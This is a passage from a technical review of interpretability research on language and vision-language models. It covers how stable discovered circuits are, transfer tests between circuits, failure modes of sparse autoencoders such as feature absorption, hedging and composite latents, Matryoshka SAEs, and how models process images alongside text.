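In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were items close to the right position, as if the position signal were only approximate. The other two mechanisms had more influence there. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism when it came last. Position became steadily weaker in the middle as the lists grew from 3 groups to 20. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same overall pattern.

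Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item at position i:

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + u · [i = l] + v · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve around p, whose width σ depends on p, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weight w is constant, while u and v depend on l and r. The researchers fitted the formula to patching results from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it on held-out combinations of places. Its predictions scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means that two probability distributions are identical.

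The earlier positional account scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. This comparison makes position look less useful than it is, because the earlier account puts all of the probability on one item. When the probability was spread over the items in a bell curve, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where in its group the answer came. Most of the improvement came from spreading the probability, and the rest came from adding the two other mechanisms.

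The formula also held when the researchers varied the phrasing and put moderate amounts of filler text between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

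On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms point to the same item and add to its score. Sorting prompts into groups cannot separate mechanisms that work together on every prompt, but it could group prompts by which mechanism contributes most. That may be why Rai and colleagues' algorithm scattered questions about the third and fourth objects across several groups in one model. It is less clear whether the three mechanisms explain the fall from 0.93 to 0.27. Neither team tested this, and the overlap between circuits fell steadily with distance rather than changing mainly in the middle of the list.

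### Different circuits for one computation

A search can also return different circuits when the model is doing the same thing. This happened when Makou and colleagues extracted their 75 circuits for copying common and rare words. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. They tested four frequency bands and a control that sampled words by their frequency, and searched each of five Pythia models three times per condition.

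At first, the results looked like evidence of specialization. Circuits for the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits for different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were larger. The researchers then took the core of connections common to all five conditions and added the connections that appeared in only one condition. If those connections did something special for rare words, adding them should help mainly with rare words. They measured

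transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain in accuracy on the circuit's own condition

In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models. The researchers call this *phantom specialization* because the circuits look specialized but work almost equally well on all the conditions.

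Repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three repetitions, yet circuits from different repetitions worked about equally well on each other's test prompts. This is probably because the model has several routes to the same result. The search removes connections one at a time, and once it has removed one route it must keep another, so tiny differences between datasets can determine which one remains.

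To check that their transfer test could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues built a case with two. They trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant that it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six models, they confirmed that disabling attention heads harmed the copying but not the memorized answers, while disabling MLPs did the reverse. The same circuit search and transfer test then gave an average efficiency of −6% between the two rules, meaning that connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

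These experiments show why overlap is a poor way to decide whether two circuits represent different mechanisms. The table compares overlap with the result of the transfer test. Overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency bands (Makou and colleagues) | 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model | 81% to 97% |
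| Copying and memorized answers (Makou and colleagues) | 0.21 | −6% |
| Task variants (Rai and colleagues) | 0.54 (median) | Both directions |
| Task variants (Rai and colleagues) | 0.55 (median) | One direction |
| Task variants (Rai and colleagues) | 0.45 (median) | Neither direction |

The two teams used different search methods and circuit sizes, so their overlap figures are only roughly comparable. Even within Rai and colleagues' data, overlap does not distinguish pairs that transfer in both directions from pairs that transfer in only one.

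A transfer test can distinguish circuits that use different mechanisms from circuits that merely look different. Researchers run each circuit on the other condition's inputs and compare it with a circuit found on those inputs. They need to test both directions, repeat the searches to measure random variation, and keep only the connections that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, which lets information travel along routes outside it. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

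When circuits transfer between two variants of a task in only one direction, the model may be using either one mechanism or two. In the largest copying model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones, even though the other tests indicated a single mechanism. The researchers attribute the difference to the size of the rare-word circuits. Size cannot explain the 86 cases of one-way transfer that Rai and colleagues found, because their circuits all contained 5% of the model's connections, but some of those circuits may have left out connections that both variants use.

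Makou and colleagues' negative result is also limited, because they defined circuits by connections between whole components. They would have missed a head that uses different signals for rare and common words, as the name mover in GPT-2 Small does for the two name orders. However, they found that swapping activations between frequency bands, at the position where the model makes its prediction, transferred the target word almost perfectly in the four larger models. This makes such a difference less likely, at least in a task as simple as copying.

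### Variation between templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are much more pessimistic about tasks that people can phrase in many ways. One of their three tasks was subject–verb agreement, in which a model must follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. They found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also varied with the template on the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

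Part of the variation between circuits comes from the search method. The usual method, EAP-IG, gradually changes one prompt into another and multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient along the way. Suppose an activation rises by 2 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 1, and stays constant in the second, when the gradient is 5. Its real contribution is 2 × 1 = 2, but EAP-IG uses the average gradient and gets 2 × 3 = 6. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change in each step by the gradient in that step. When they repeated the search on new prompts from the same template, their circuits varied no more than EAP-IG's, and often less, but circuits still differed between templates.

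They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited. If so, someone who edits a circuit to change a model's behaviour cannot know what the edit will do on untested phrasings. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit from one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

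However, most of their evidence is overlap between circuits, which the copying experiments show can be misleading. They found almost no overlap, which suggests separate mechanisms more strongly than the 37% that Makou and colleagues found in their largest model. The failed edit also shows that at least one circuit did not transfer, but one example cannot show how often circuits from different templates would fail on each other's prompts.

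Wu and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to have few nonzero weights, in the hope that such models would have to reuse one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in models with fewer nonzero weights. But the overlap between circuits for two different tasks also rose, to about the same level as the overlap between circuits for different templates of one of those tasks, so the models may simply have been using the same components for many unrelated purposes.

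The researchers are less worried about very poor faithfulness scores on single prompts, because faithfulness is a ratio that can become very large when the full model barely shows the behaviour. Suppose that changing "book" to "books" shifts the full model's verb probabilities by 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.42. The circuit's faithfulness is then 21, although the two shifts differ by only 0.4. A small denominator doesn't explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because they measured KL divergence, which has no such denominator.

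### An agreement circuit that works on natural sentences

A circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B generalizes to new kinds of sentence much better than these results might suggest. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found it using template sentences in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb, with openings such as "The key to the cabinet". The circuit contains just 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons respond to plural subjects, the head carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons adjust the scores of the possible verbs.

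The researchers measured the model's preference for the right verb as a difference in log probability, which averaged 3.48 on the template sentences. When they replaced the circuit's activations with averages, the preference fell to 0.76, so the circuit was responsible for (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78% of it, a figure they call *necessity*. They then replaced the circuit's activations with ones from the same sentence with "keys" as the subject. This produced 83% of the change that replacing the subject itself would have caused, which they call *sufficiency*.

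The circuit's necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles, nearly as high as on the templates. The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses, and somewhat less well on simple sentences with nothing between subject and verb. It failed on templates with an added adverb.

This is good evidence that a circuit found on templates can explain how the model handles natural text, but the test is more lenient than a faithfulness test. Yao and colleagues changed the circuit and left the rest of the model running, so they did not test whether the circuit could do the task alone. They describe the circuit as one route for information about grammatical number, and a second attention head also carries some of this information. They chose the components partly by hand and had to write a matching singular or plural version of each Wikipedia sentence.

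The result may be compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that agreement circuits vary with the template. A model could use one main route for most sentences, along with many minor ones that change with the wording. A search that keeps hundreds of connections would then return different circuits for different templates, while a search for the few most important components would keep returning the main route. Alternatively, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B may handle agreement differently. Running both methods on the same model and templates, and testing every circuit on every template, would show which explanation is right.

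## Inputs composed of parts and the failures of sparse dictionaries

Most natural inputs are *compositional*, meaning that they consist of reusable parts that combine in many ways. For example, one picture shows a red triangle, and others show red squares and blue triangles. A sparse dictionary describes each activation as a sum of a few entries, ideally one for each part. In practice, entries often correspond to combinations of parts, or to parts with odd exceptions. Several of these failures occur even with just a few artificial features, so they do not depend on the size of the model.

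### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder calculates the latents' strengths z from a list of activations h, and its decoder uses the dictionary D to reconstruct h:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

where ĥ is the reconstruction and training sets W, b, D and c. In the recipe that the AI company Anthropic published in *Circuits Updates* (2024), training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

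where dᵢ is the dictionary entry for latent i and λ sets the weight of the second term, the sparsity penalty. Multiplying each strength by the length of its entry closes a loophole, since an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the entries longer.

A stronger sparsity penalty makes reconstruction worse. On a one-layer transformer, raising the penalty's weight λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active latents from about 100 to 20 but raised the normalised reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.13. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. Neither approach measures whether a latent matches anything the network uses. Researchers hope that good reconstruction and sparsity will produce latents that do.

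### The toy model of superposition

That hope comes partly from a toy model that Anthropic researchers built in 2022 to study when a network would store more features than it has neurons. The model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then estimates the original features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

In the simplest case, the toy model stores two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, h is positive, and the model outputs h for the first feature and 0 for the second. If only the second is active, h is negative, and the model outputs 0 for the first and −h for the second. But if both have a strength of 1, h is 0 and the model wrongly outputs 0 for both. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25% of inputs. If each is active on half of the inputs, that rises to 25%. Superposition therefore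 works well when features are sparse and seldom coincide, and the basic version of the toy model assumes that they are sparse and independent.

Under the same assumptions, an SAE can undo the compression. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested a four-latent SAE on activations made from four independent features, one active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly. But features of compositional data are not independent. For example, anything with a shape also has a colour, and every poodle is a dog.

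### Composite latents

Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and a red triangle activates both with a strength of 1. An SAE with a latent for each has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single "red triangle" latent could instead point halfway between the two directions. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so this latent needs a strength of about 1.41 and the penalty is 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the single "red triangle" latent.

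Composites need more dictionary entries than separate latents. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 entries as separate latents and 100 as composites, which is still few for an SAE with tens of thousands of entries. If the objects also come in ten sizes, separate latents take 30 entries and composites take 1,000. Composites also save more of the penalty in this case, reducing it from 3λ to √3λ, or about 1.73λ.

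Even if all 100 composites had accurate labels, a researcher reading them would miss how simple the network's scheme is. Someone who knew the 20 parts could predict how the network represents a purple hexagon without having seen one, which a list of the other 99 combinations wouldn't allow. A composite can be correct, since a network might treat some combination specially, but the loss is lower for the composite whether or not the network does so.

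Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, described this incentive and argued that it explains *feature splitting* in real SAEs. One of Anthropic's SAEs, with 512 latents, had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A larger one, with 16,384, had separate latents for "the" in different branches of mathematics. Anthropic suggested that the language model might contain these fine distinctions. Till thinks it more likely that the model represents "the" and the topic separately and that the SAE combines them. In later work cited by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary entries split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", which gives Till's view some support.

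Composites can also displace rare features from the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary already has latents for "red" and "triangle" and has one free entry. Using it for "red triangle" reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ each time the pair occurs. Using it for a rare feature of strength 1 removes an error of 1 each time that feature occurs but adds a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.1, the net reductions in loss are about 0.06 and 0.9 per occurrence, so the composite reduces the total loss more if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature. Frequency differences this large are common in text, and the rare feature may be the one a researcher cares about.

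*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with two pairs of features, which stood for two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one feature from each pair, and a toy network compressed the four features into two numbers. When both features in an input always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs found combinations of features almost every time.

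Commenters on the post objected that the training data doesn't indicate which directions count as "colour" and "shape". When the two features in an input always have equal strength, every data point lies on a diagonal between them, so the combinations are arguably the real features. The author who replied accepted this criticism. In a fairer test, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. The SAEs then found the original features more often, but still not reliably. These experiments show that composites can arise in very small cases, but provide little evidence of how common they are in language models.

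### Absorption

The pressure to activate few latents also causes a less visible problem when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so in the ideal dictionary it would activate both a "short" latent and a "starts with S" latent. But the dictionary can activate fewer latents by adding the "starts with S" direction to the entry for "short" and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. The general latent then looks like a detector of words that start with S, but it misses "short" for no apparent reason. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

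A single change produced this failure in the four-feature example. The second feature became active only when the first was, though it still occurred just as often. The first feature's latent then stopped responding whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's dictionary entry became a sum of both features. The SAE still recovered the two features that remained independent.

To look for absorption in a language model, the researchers used the first letter of a word, a feature whose correct value they knew for every word. They gave Gemma-2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", trained probes to read the letter from the model's activations, and examined hundreds of published SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. No SAE's letter latents performed as well as the probes. One latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every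 word starting with S and no others.

The latent for S was inactive on "short", while a latent for the word "short" was active. The entry for "short" was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's direction as the entry for S, but its latent was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. That effect was no longer significant when the part of the entry along the probe's direction was deleted first. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the latent labeled as the word "short" rather than the one labeled as S.

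The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if three conditions hold:

- The probe identifies its first letter, but every latent for that letter is inactive.
- The latent with the largest effect on the answer points at least slightly in the probe's direction.
- That effect is clearly larger than any other latent's.

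This count is conservative because it excludes words for which several latents jointly represent the letter, or for which the letter latent activates weakly instead of not at all. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for two other language models. The rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. In a later comparison by another team, an ordinary SAE with 65,536 latents, about 40 active at a time, had an absorption rate of 0.49.

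Checking the inputs that most activate a latent does not reveal absorption, because the absorbed words are not among them. A "deception" latent with such gaps could look convincing and still miss whole categories of deception.

The opposite loss can also occur, with specific features disappearing into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this "absorption" too, and calculated when it pays. They assume that each specific feature, such as "apple" or "pear", is the sum of a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 and a part of its own of length α. If k of them are active together, separate latents reconstruct the activations perfectly and cost λk, where λ is now a fixed charge per active latent. A lone "fruit" latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The general latent is therefore cheaper when

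λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and three fruits, the threshold is 0.375. SAEs trained on artificial data switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings, and in the other four they kept both a general latent and specific ones. In SAEs for a small Pythia model, the relative prominence of general and specific directions varied across word families roughly as predicted. Adding a general direction to the model's activations had the same median effect on its output as adding a specific one, so the experiment doesn't show which of them is basic to the model.

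### Hedging

Absorption occurs when the dictionary has room for both features. If it has room for only one, and the two are correlated, the latent for that feature tends to pick up part of the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this problem and traced it to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

Suppose an SAE has one latent, which is active with a strength of 1 whenever feature f₁ is present, and its entry is f₁ + c·f₂. The decoder also adds a constant amount of f₂ to every reconstruction. The error is smallest when the constant equals the frequency of f₂ without f₁, and

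c = P(f₂ given f₁) − P(f₂ without f₁)

This simplified calculation gives the right sign for all four cases that the researchers tried:

| Relationship | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | c | Result in the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | f₂ mixed in at about a quarter of the weight of f₁ |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Mixing, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
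| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of f₂ mixed in |

A high penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated, because mixing them then makes the latent active on some inputs that contain only f₂, which adds to the penalty. An SAE with two latents recovered both correlated features correctly. Ordinary correlation is therefore harmless if there are enough latents, but a strict hierarchy leads to absorption.

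Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but even very wide SAEs seem to miss some. To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old entries contained parts of features that the new latents now represented, the extra training should remove those parts. They measured how much the old entries changed along the new latents' directions and subtracted the change along random directions. In Gemma-2 2B, hedging was severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and fell steeply in larger ones, but some remained at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

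In one case, a single added latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The theory predicts this kind of overlap.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that SAEs mix correlated features if too few latents are active, and learn other mixed solutions if too many are. Most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

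### Features that lie on curves

The features described so far are single directions that are more or less active, but some features span several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a feature irreducibly multi-dimensional if it cannot be split into simpler parts that are independent or never occur together. Using SAEs, they found such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The best-known example is a circle on which the days of the week appear in order.

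A circle has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, but these are not separate features, because a day needs both and each limits the other. An SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so it could cover the circle with four latents pointing right, left, up and down. For seven evenly spaced days on a circle of radius 1, with one day on an axis, the average penalty is about 1.27λ. With seven latents, one for each day, it is λ. The penalty therefore favours seven latents that have good labels but look unrelated. The labels leave out the order of the days, which a network could use to find the day two days after Saturday. The angles between the latents' directions still contain that order, but a researcher has to examine all seven together to find it.

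Continuous quantities cause more trouble, because no finite set of points covers a circle exactly. If n evenly spaced latents are active one at a time, the largest squared error is sin²(π/n), which is 0.15 for 8 latents, 0.04 for 16 and 0.01 for 32. Each doubling reduces the error, so an SAE can keep using more latents for one feature as it grows. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes between placing latents at points along the curve, as here, and using a fixed group of latents whose combinations span the space around it. A latent in such a group need not mean much on its own.

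*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues more generally that every SAE design contains an assumption about the geometry of the network's concepts. The encoder determines the shape of the region in which each latent can be active, and a latent can be specific to one concept only if that shape fits the way the network arranges its concepts.

A latent in a standard SAE is active when a weighted sum of activations exceeds a threshold, so it is active only on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network places "cold", "warm" and "hot" at −1, 0 and 1 along a single direction. A single threshold can separate "hot" or "cold" from the other two, but not "warm". A different encoder might isolate "warm" but fail on some other arrangement. Hindupur and colleagues suggest choosing the encoder to suit the arrangement of concepts if it is known, but in an unfamiliar network that arrangement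 is part of what the researcher is trying to discover.

### Nested dictionaries

The most developed remedy for absorption is the *Matryoshka* SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents to reconstruct activations five times, using the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss is the sum of the five errors. If the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" is not, switching off "starts with S" on the word "short" would increase the error of the first reconstruction. General features tend to end up early in the dictionary and specific ones later.

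The researchers compared this design with a standard one on Gemma-2 2B, with about 40 latents active per token in both:

| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The entries also overlapped less with one another, which suggests fewer composites, though training took about 50% longer. Absorption fell sharply with only a small loss of accuracy, which shows that absorption results from the training objective and is not inevitable in dictionaries.

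The remedy makes hedging worse, however, because the first 2,048 latents are in effect a narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* points out that, in the encoder, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent, while absorption subtracts some. In a toy example with one general and three specific features, giving the inner reconstruction a weight of 0.25 made these effects roughly cancel, and the SAE came close to the true features. On Gemma-2 2B, an intermediate weight did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks. No single weight is right for every feature, because the best one depends on how often the features occur together.

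Some of the broader claims for these designs now look less secure. Besides absorption, Bussmann and colleagues relied on two tests that remove a few latents and check whether the intended concept disappears while others remain. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that SAEs trained for longer could score lower on both tests. At some settings, SAEs closer to the known features of artificial data also scored lower on one of them. Chanin recommends abandoning both. The audit did not cover the absorption rate, which measures one specific failure rather than overall quality, so the audit gives no reason to doubt that this rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05.

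### Tests with known features

A language model's true features are unknown, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. About 34 features are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, and compared every latent with the feature it matched best.

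Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, but their average F1 score peaked at about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. Stronger correlations between features improved the SAEs' reconstructions but slightly lowered their F1 scores, as one would expect if SAEs reconstruct more accurately by mixing features.

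Good reconstruction could be misleading. One design, the matching pursuit SAE, picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the true features poorly. With the features packed into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its reconstructions improved but its match with the features got worse.

Every feature in this benchmark is a straight direction, so curved features cannot explain the errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. They seem right about the SAEs and their training for this data. But the benchmark cannot test the hypothesis, because they built the data to satisfy it, and curved features in real activations may cause additional errors. The SAEs also had only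 a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes some hedging almost inevitable but is probably realistic for language models.

### What a larger dictionary changes

A larger dictionary reduces some of these failures and aggravates others:

| Failure | Property of the data | Effect of adding latents to a standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Correlated features, with too few latents for all of them | Smaller, but still present at 65,536 latents |
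| Absorption | One feature implies another | Larger |
| Composite latents | Parts that often occur together | Often larger, since there is room for more combinations |
| Curved features | Values along a circle or curve | Smaller reconstruction error, but more latents for the same feature |

When Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost all of their measures, while other designs often got worse. They also cite a finding that when dictionary size doubled, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely.

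A commenter on Till's post described the extreme case, in which an SAE with unlimited latents gives every possible activation its own latent. The SAE would reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time, but its dictionary would be a list of inputs that explains nothing. More computing power alone therefore may not fix SAEs for compositional data, and the training objective has to reward finding the parts.

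### Which property belongs to which object

Even a dictionary with one clean latent for every part would not show how the parts are combined. A picture of a red triangle beside a blue square activates "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square", and so does a picture of a blue triangle beside a red square. Composite latents such as "red triangle" would distinguish the two pictures, so the separate latents that researchers usually want are worse in this respect.

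Text is a little easier, because an SAE produces a separate list for each token, and "red" may be active at the word "triangle". But a language model must also track pairings across a passage. For example, if a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model may have to say which city Bob lives in. Feng and Steinhardt studied prompts like this in 2023. According to Anthropic's summary of their results, the activations at "France" seem to be the sum of a part for the country and a part that acts as an abstract tag for a person in the text. Copying an attribute's activations into another context made the model assign the attribute to the entity with the corresponding tag, even when the two contexts concerned different kinds of things. These tags resemble the pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found in their lists of names and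 objects.

Feng and Steinhardt found that valid tags form a continuous space with at least two dimensions, not a short list of separate directions, and that the model answered correctly only if the two people's tags were different enough. An SAE would have to divide that space among separate latents, as it does with a circle. To find out who lives where, a researcher would then have to match the tag latents at "France" and "Thailand" with the right people, and this match can't be read from the label of any single latent.

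## Models that take both images and text

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on models that take either text or images. A *vision-language model* takes both. If a method fails on such a model, the cause may be something particular to images, or it may be the combination of two kinds of input, whatever those kinds are.

### How a language model reads an image

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. CLIP can match images with captions, but it does not generate text.

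Models that answer questions about images usually combine a vision network with a language model. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which a vision encoder, often the image half of CLIP, produces a sequence of vectors for different patches of the image. A small network called a projector converts each vector to the length of the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes these *visual tokens* and the text tokens together in the same layers. In the simplest version, developers train only the projector. Gemma-3-4B, for example, divides each image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 visual tokens.

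Unlike a text token, a visual token has no readable word attached, so a researcher who finds a latent that activates on one still has to work out what the token represents.

### The gap between image and text vectors

CLIP trains on batches of N images with their captions. *Cross the Gap* (2025) explains that training raises the cosine similarity of the N correct pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Even after this training, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, so a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" do not end up with nearly the same vector. Researchers call this separation the *modality gap* and usually measure it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector.

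A small example shows how a model can match captions correctly despite the gap. Suppose the first coordinate stands for dogs, the second for cats, and the third only for the modality:

| | Photograph | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
| Cat | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

The dog photograph has a similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 with its own caption and −0.36 with the cat's, so the correct caption ranks higher. But its similarity with the cat photograph is 0.36, which is higher than with its own caption. CLIP's training doesn't penalise this because it never compares two photographs. A method that groups these four vectors by similarity would put the photographs in one group and the captions in another, instead of grouping them by animal.

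The gap seems to come largely from the training objective. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports a gap of about 0.34 to 0.35 in models trained with vectors of 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to how this kind of training arranges vectors in a high-dimensional space, and reduces it by adding loss terms that spread the vectors more evenly. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as the encoders grow, but that its size does not track how well the models classify images.

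### Neurons for an idea in any form

Early work on CLIP gave reason to hope that a model trained on both images and text would be easier to interpret. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons that respond to one person or idea in many forms. The best known responds to photographs of spiders, pictures of the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, drawn or in costume. Neuroscientists had earlier found a similar neuron in a human brain, which responds to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. OpenAI's summary of the work describes most neurons in the CLIP model as readily interpretable.

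However, these neurons belong to CLIP's image network, which received the word "spider" as a picture of letters. The finding therefore shows that a neuron can respond to very different images, but not that images and typed text activate the same components. Goh and colleagues also labelled neurons partly by looking at the images that activated them most, a technique that had misled researchers studying BERT.

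The team also found no "San Francisco" neuron, although CLIP can often recognise photographs taken there. They suspect that the information lies in a direction or a more complicated shape across many neurons. A neuron that responds to many kinds of input can also cause mistakes. One finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers used the string to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

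### One task in two forms

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested whether models use the same components for images and typed text. They wrote five tasks, each with matching image and text versions. In the counting task, for example, the model sees either a picture of some objects or a list of them and has to say how many are bananas. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects in a scene, facts about a person or landmark, and the sentiment of a scene. The three models they tested, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, were usually more accurate on the text versions.

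For each version, the researchers found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. They divided each circuit into three stages: the positions that hold the data (the image or its text equivalent), the positions of the question, and the last position, where the model produces its answer. They measured how much the two circuits' components overlapped at each stage, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance. Then they swapped one stage at a time between the circuits and measured faithfulness again.

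| Stage | Average overlap | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Answer | 38% | Little change |

The circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. But the components for the question and the answer had much the same function in both circuits, as with the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues studied. Only the components for the data differed in function. In one of the five tasks, the image version is a picture of the same calculation as the text version, such as "56 + 14", on a white background. Even there, the components that process the typed calculation could not replace those that process the picture.

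Nikankin and colleagues then asked why the models do worse on images. They compared visual tokens with the tokens of the matching text at each layer and found that the two became more similar in later layers. By then, however, the model had already moved much of the information to later positions in the prompt. The researchers therefore ran each image prompt twice, replacing the visual tokens' early-layer activations in the second run with later-layer activations from the first. This raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between image and text versions. Gains ranged from 0.3 points on factual recall in one model to 17.8 on sentiment in another.

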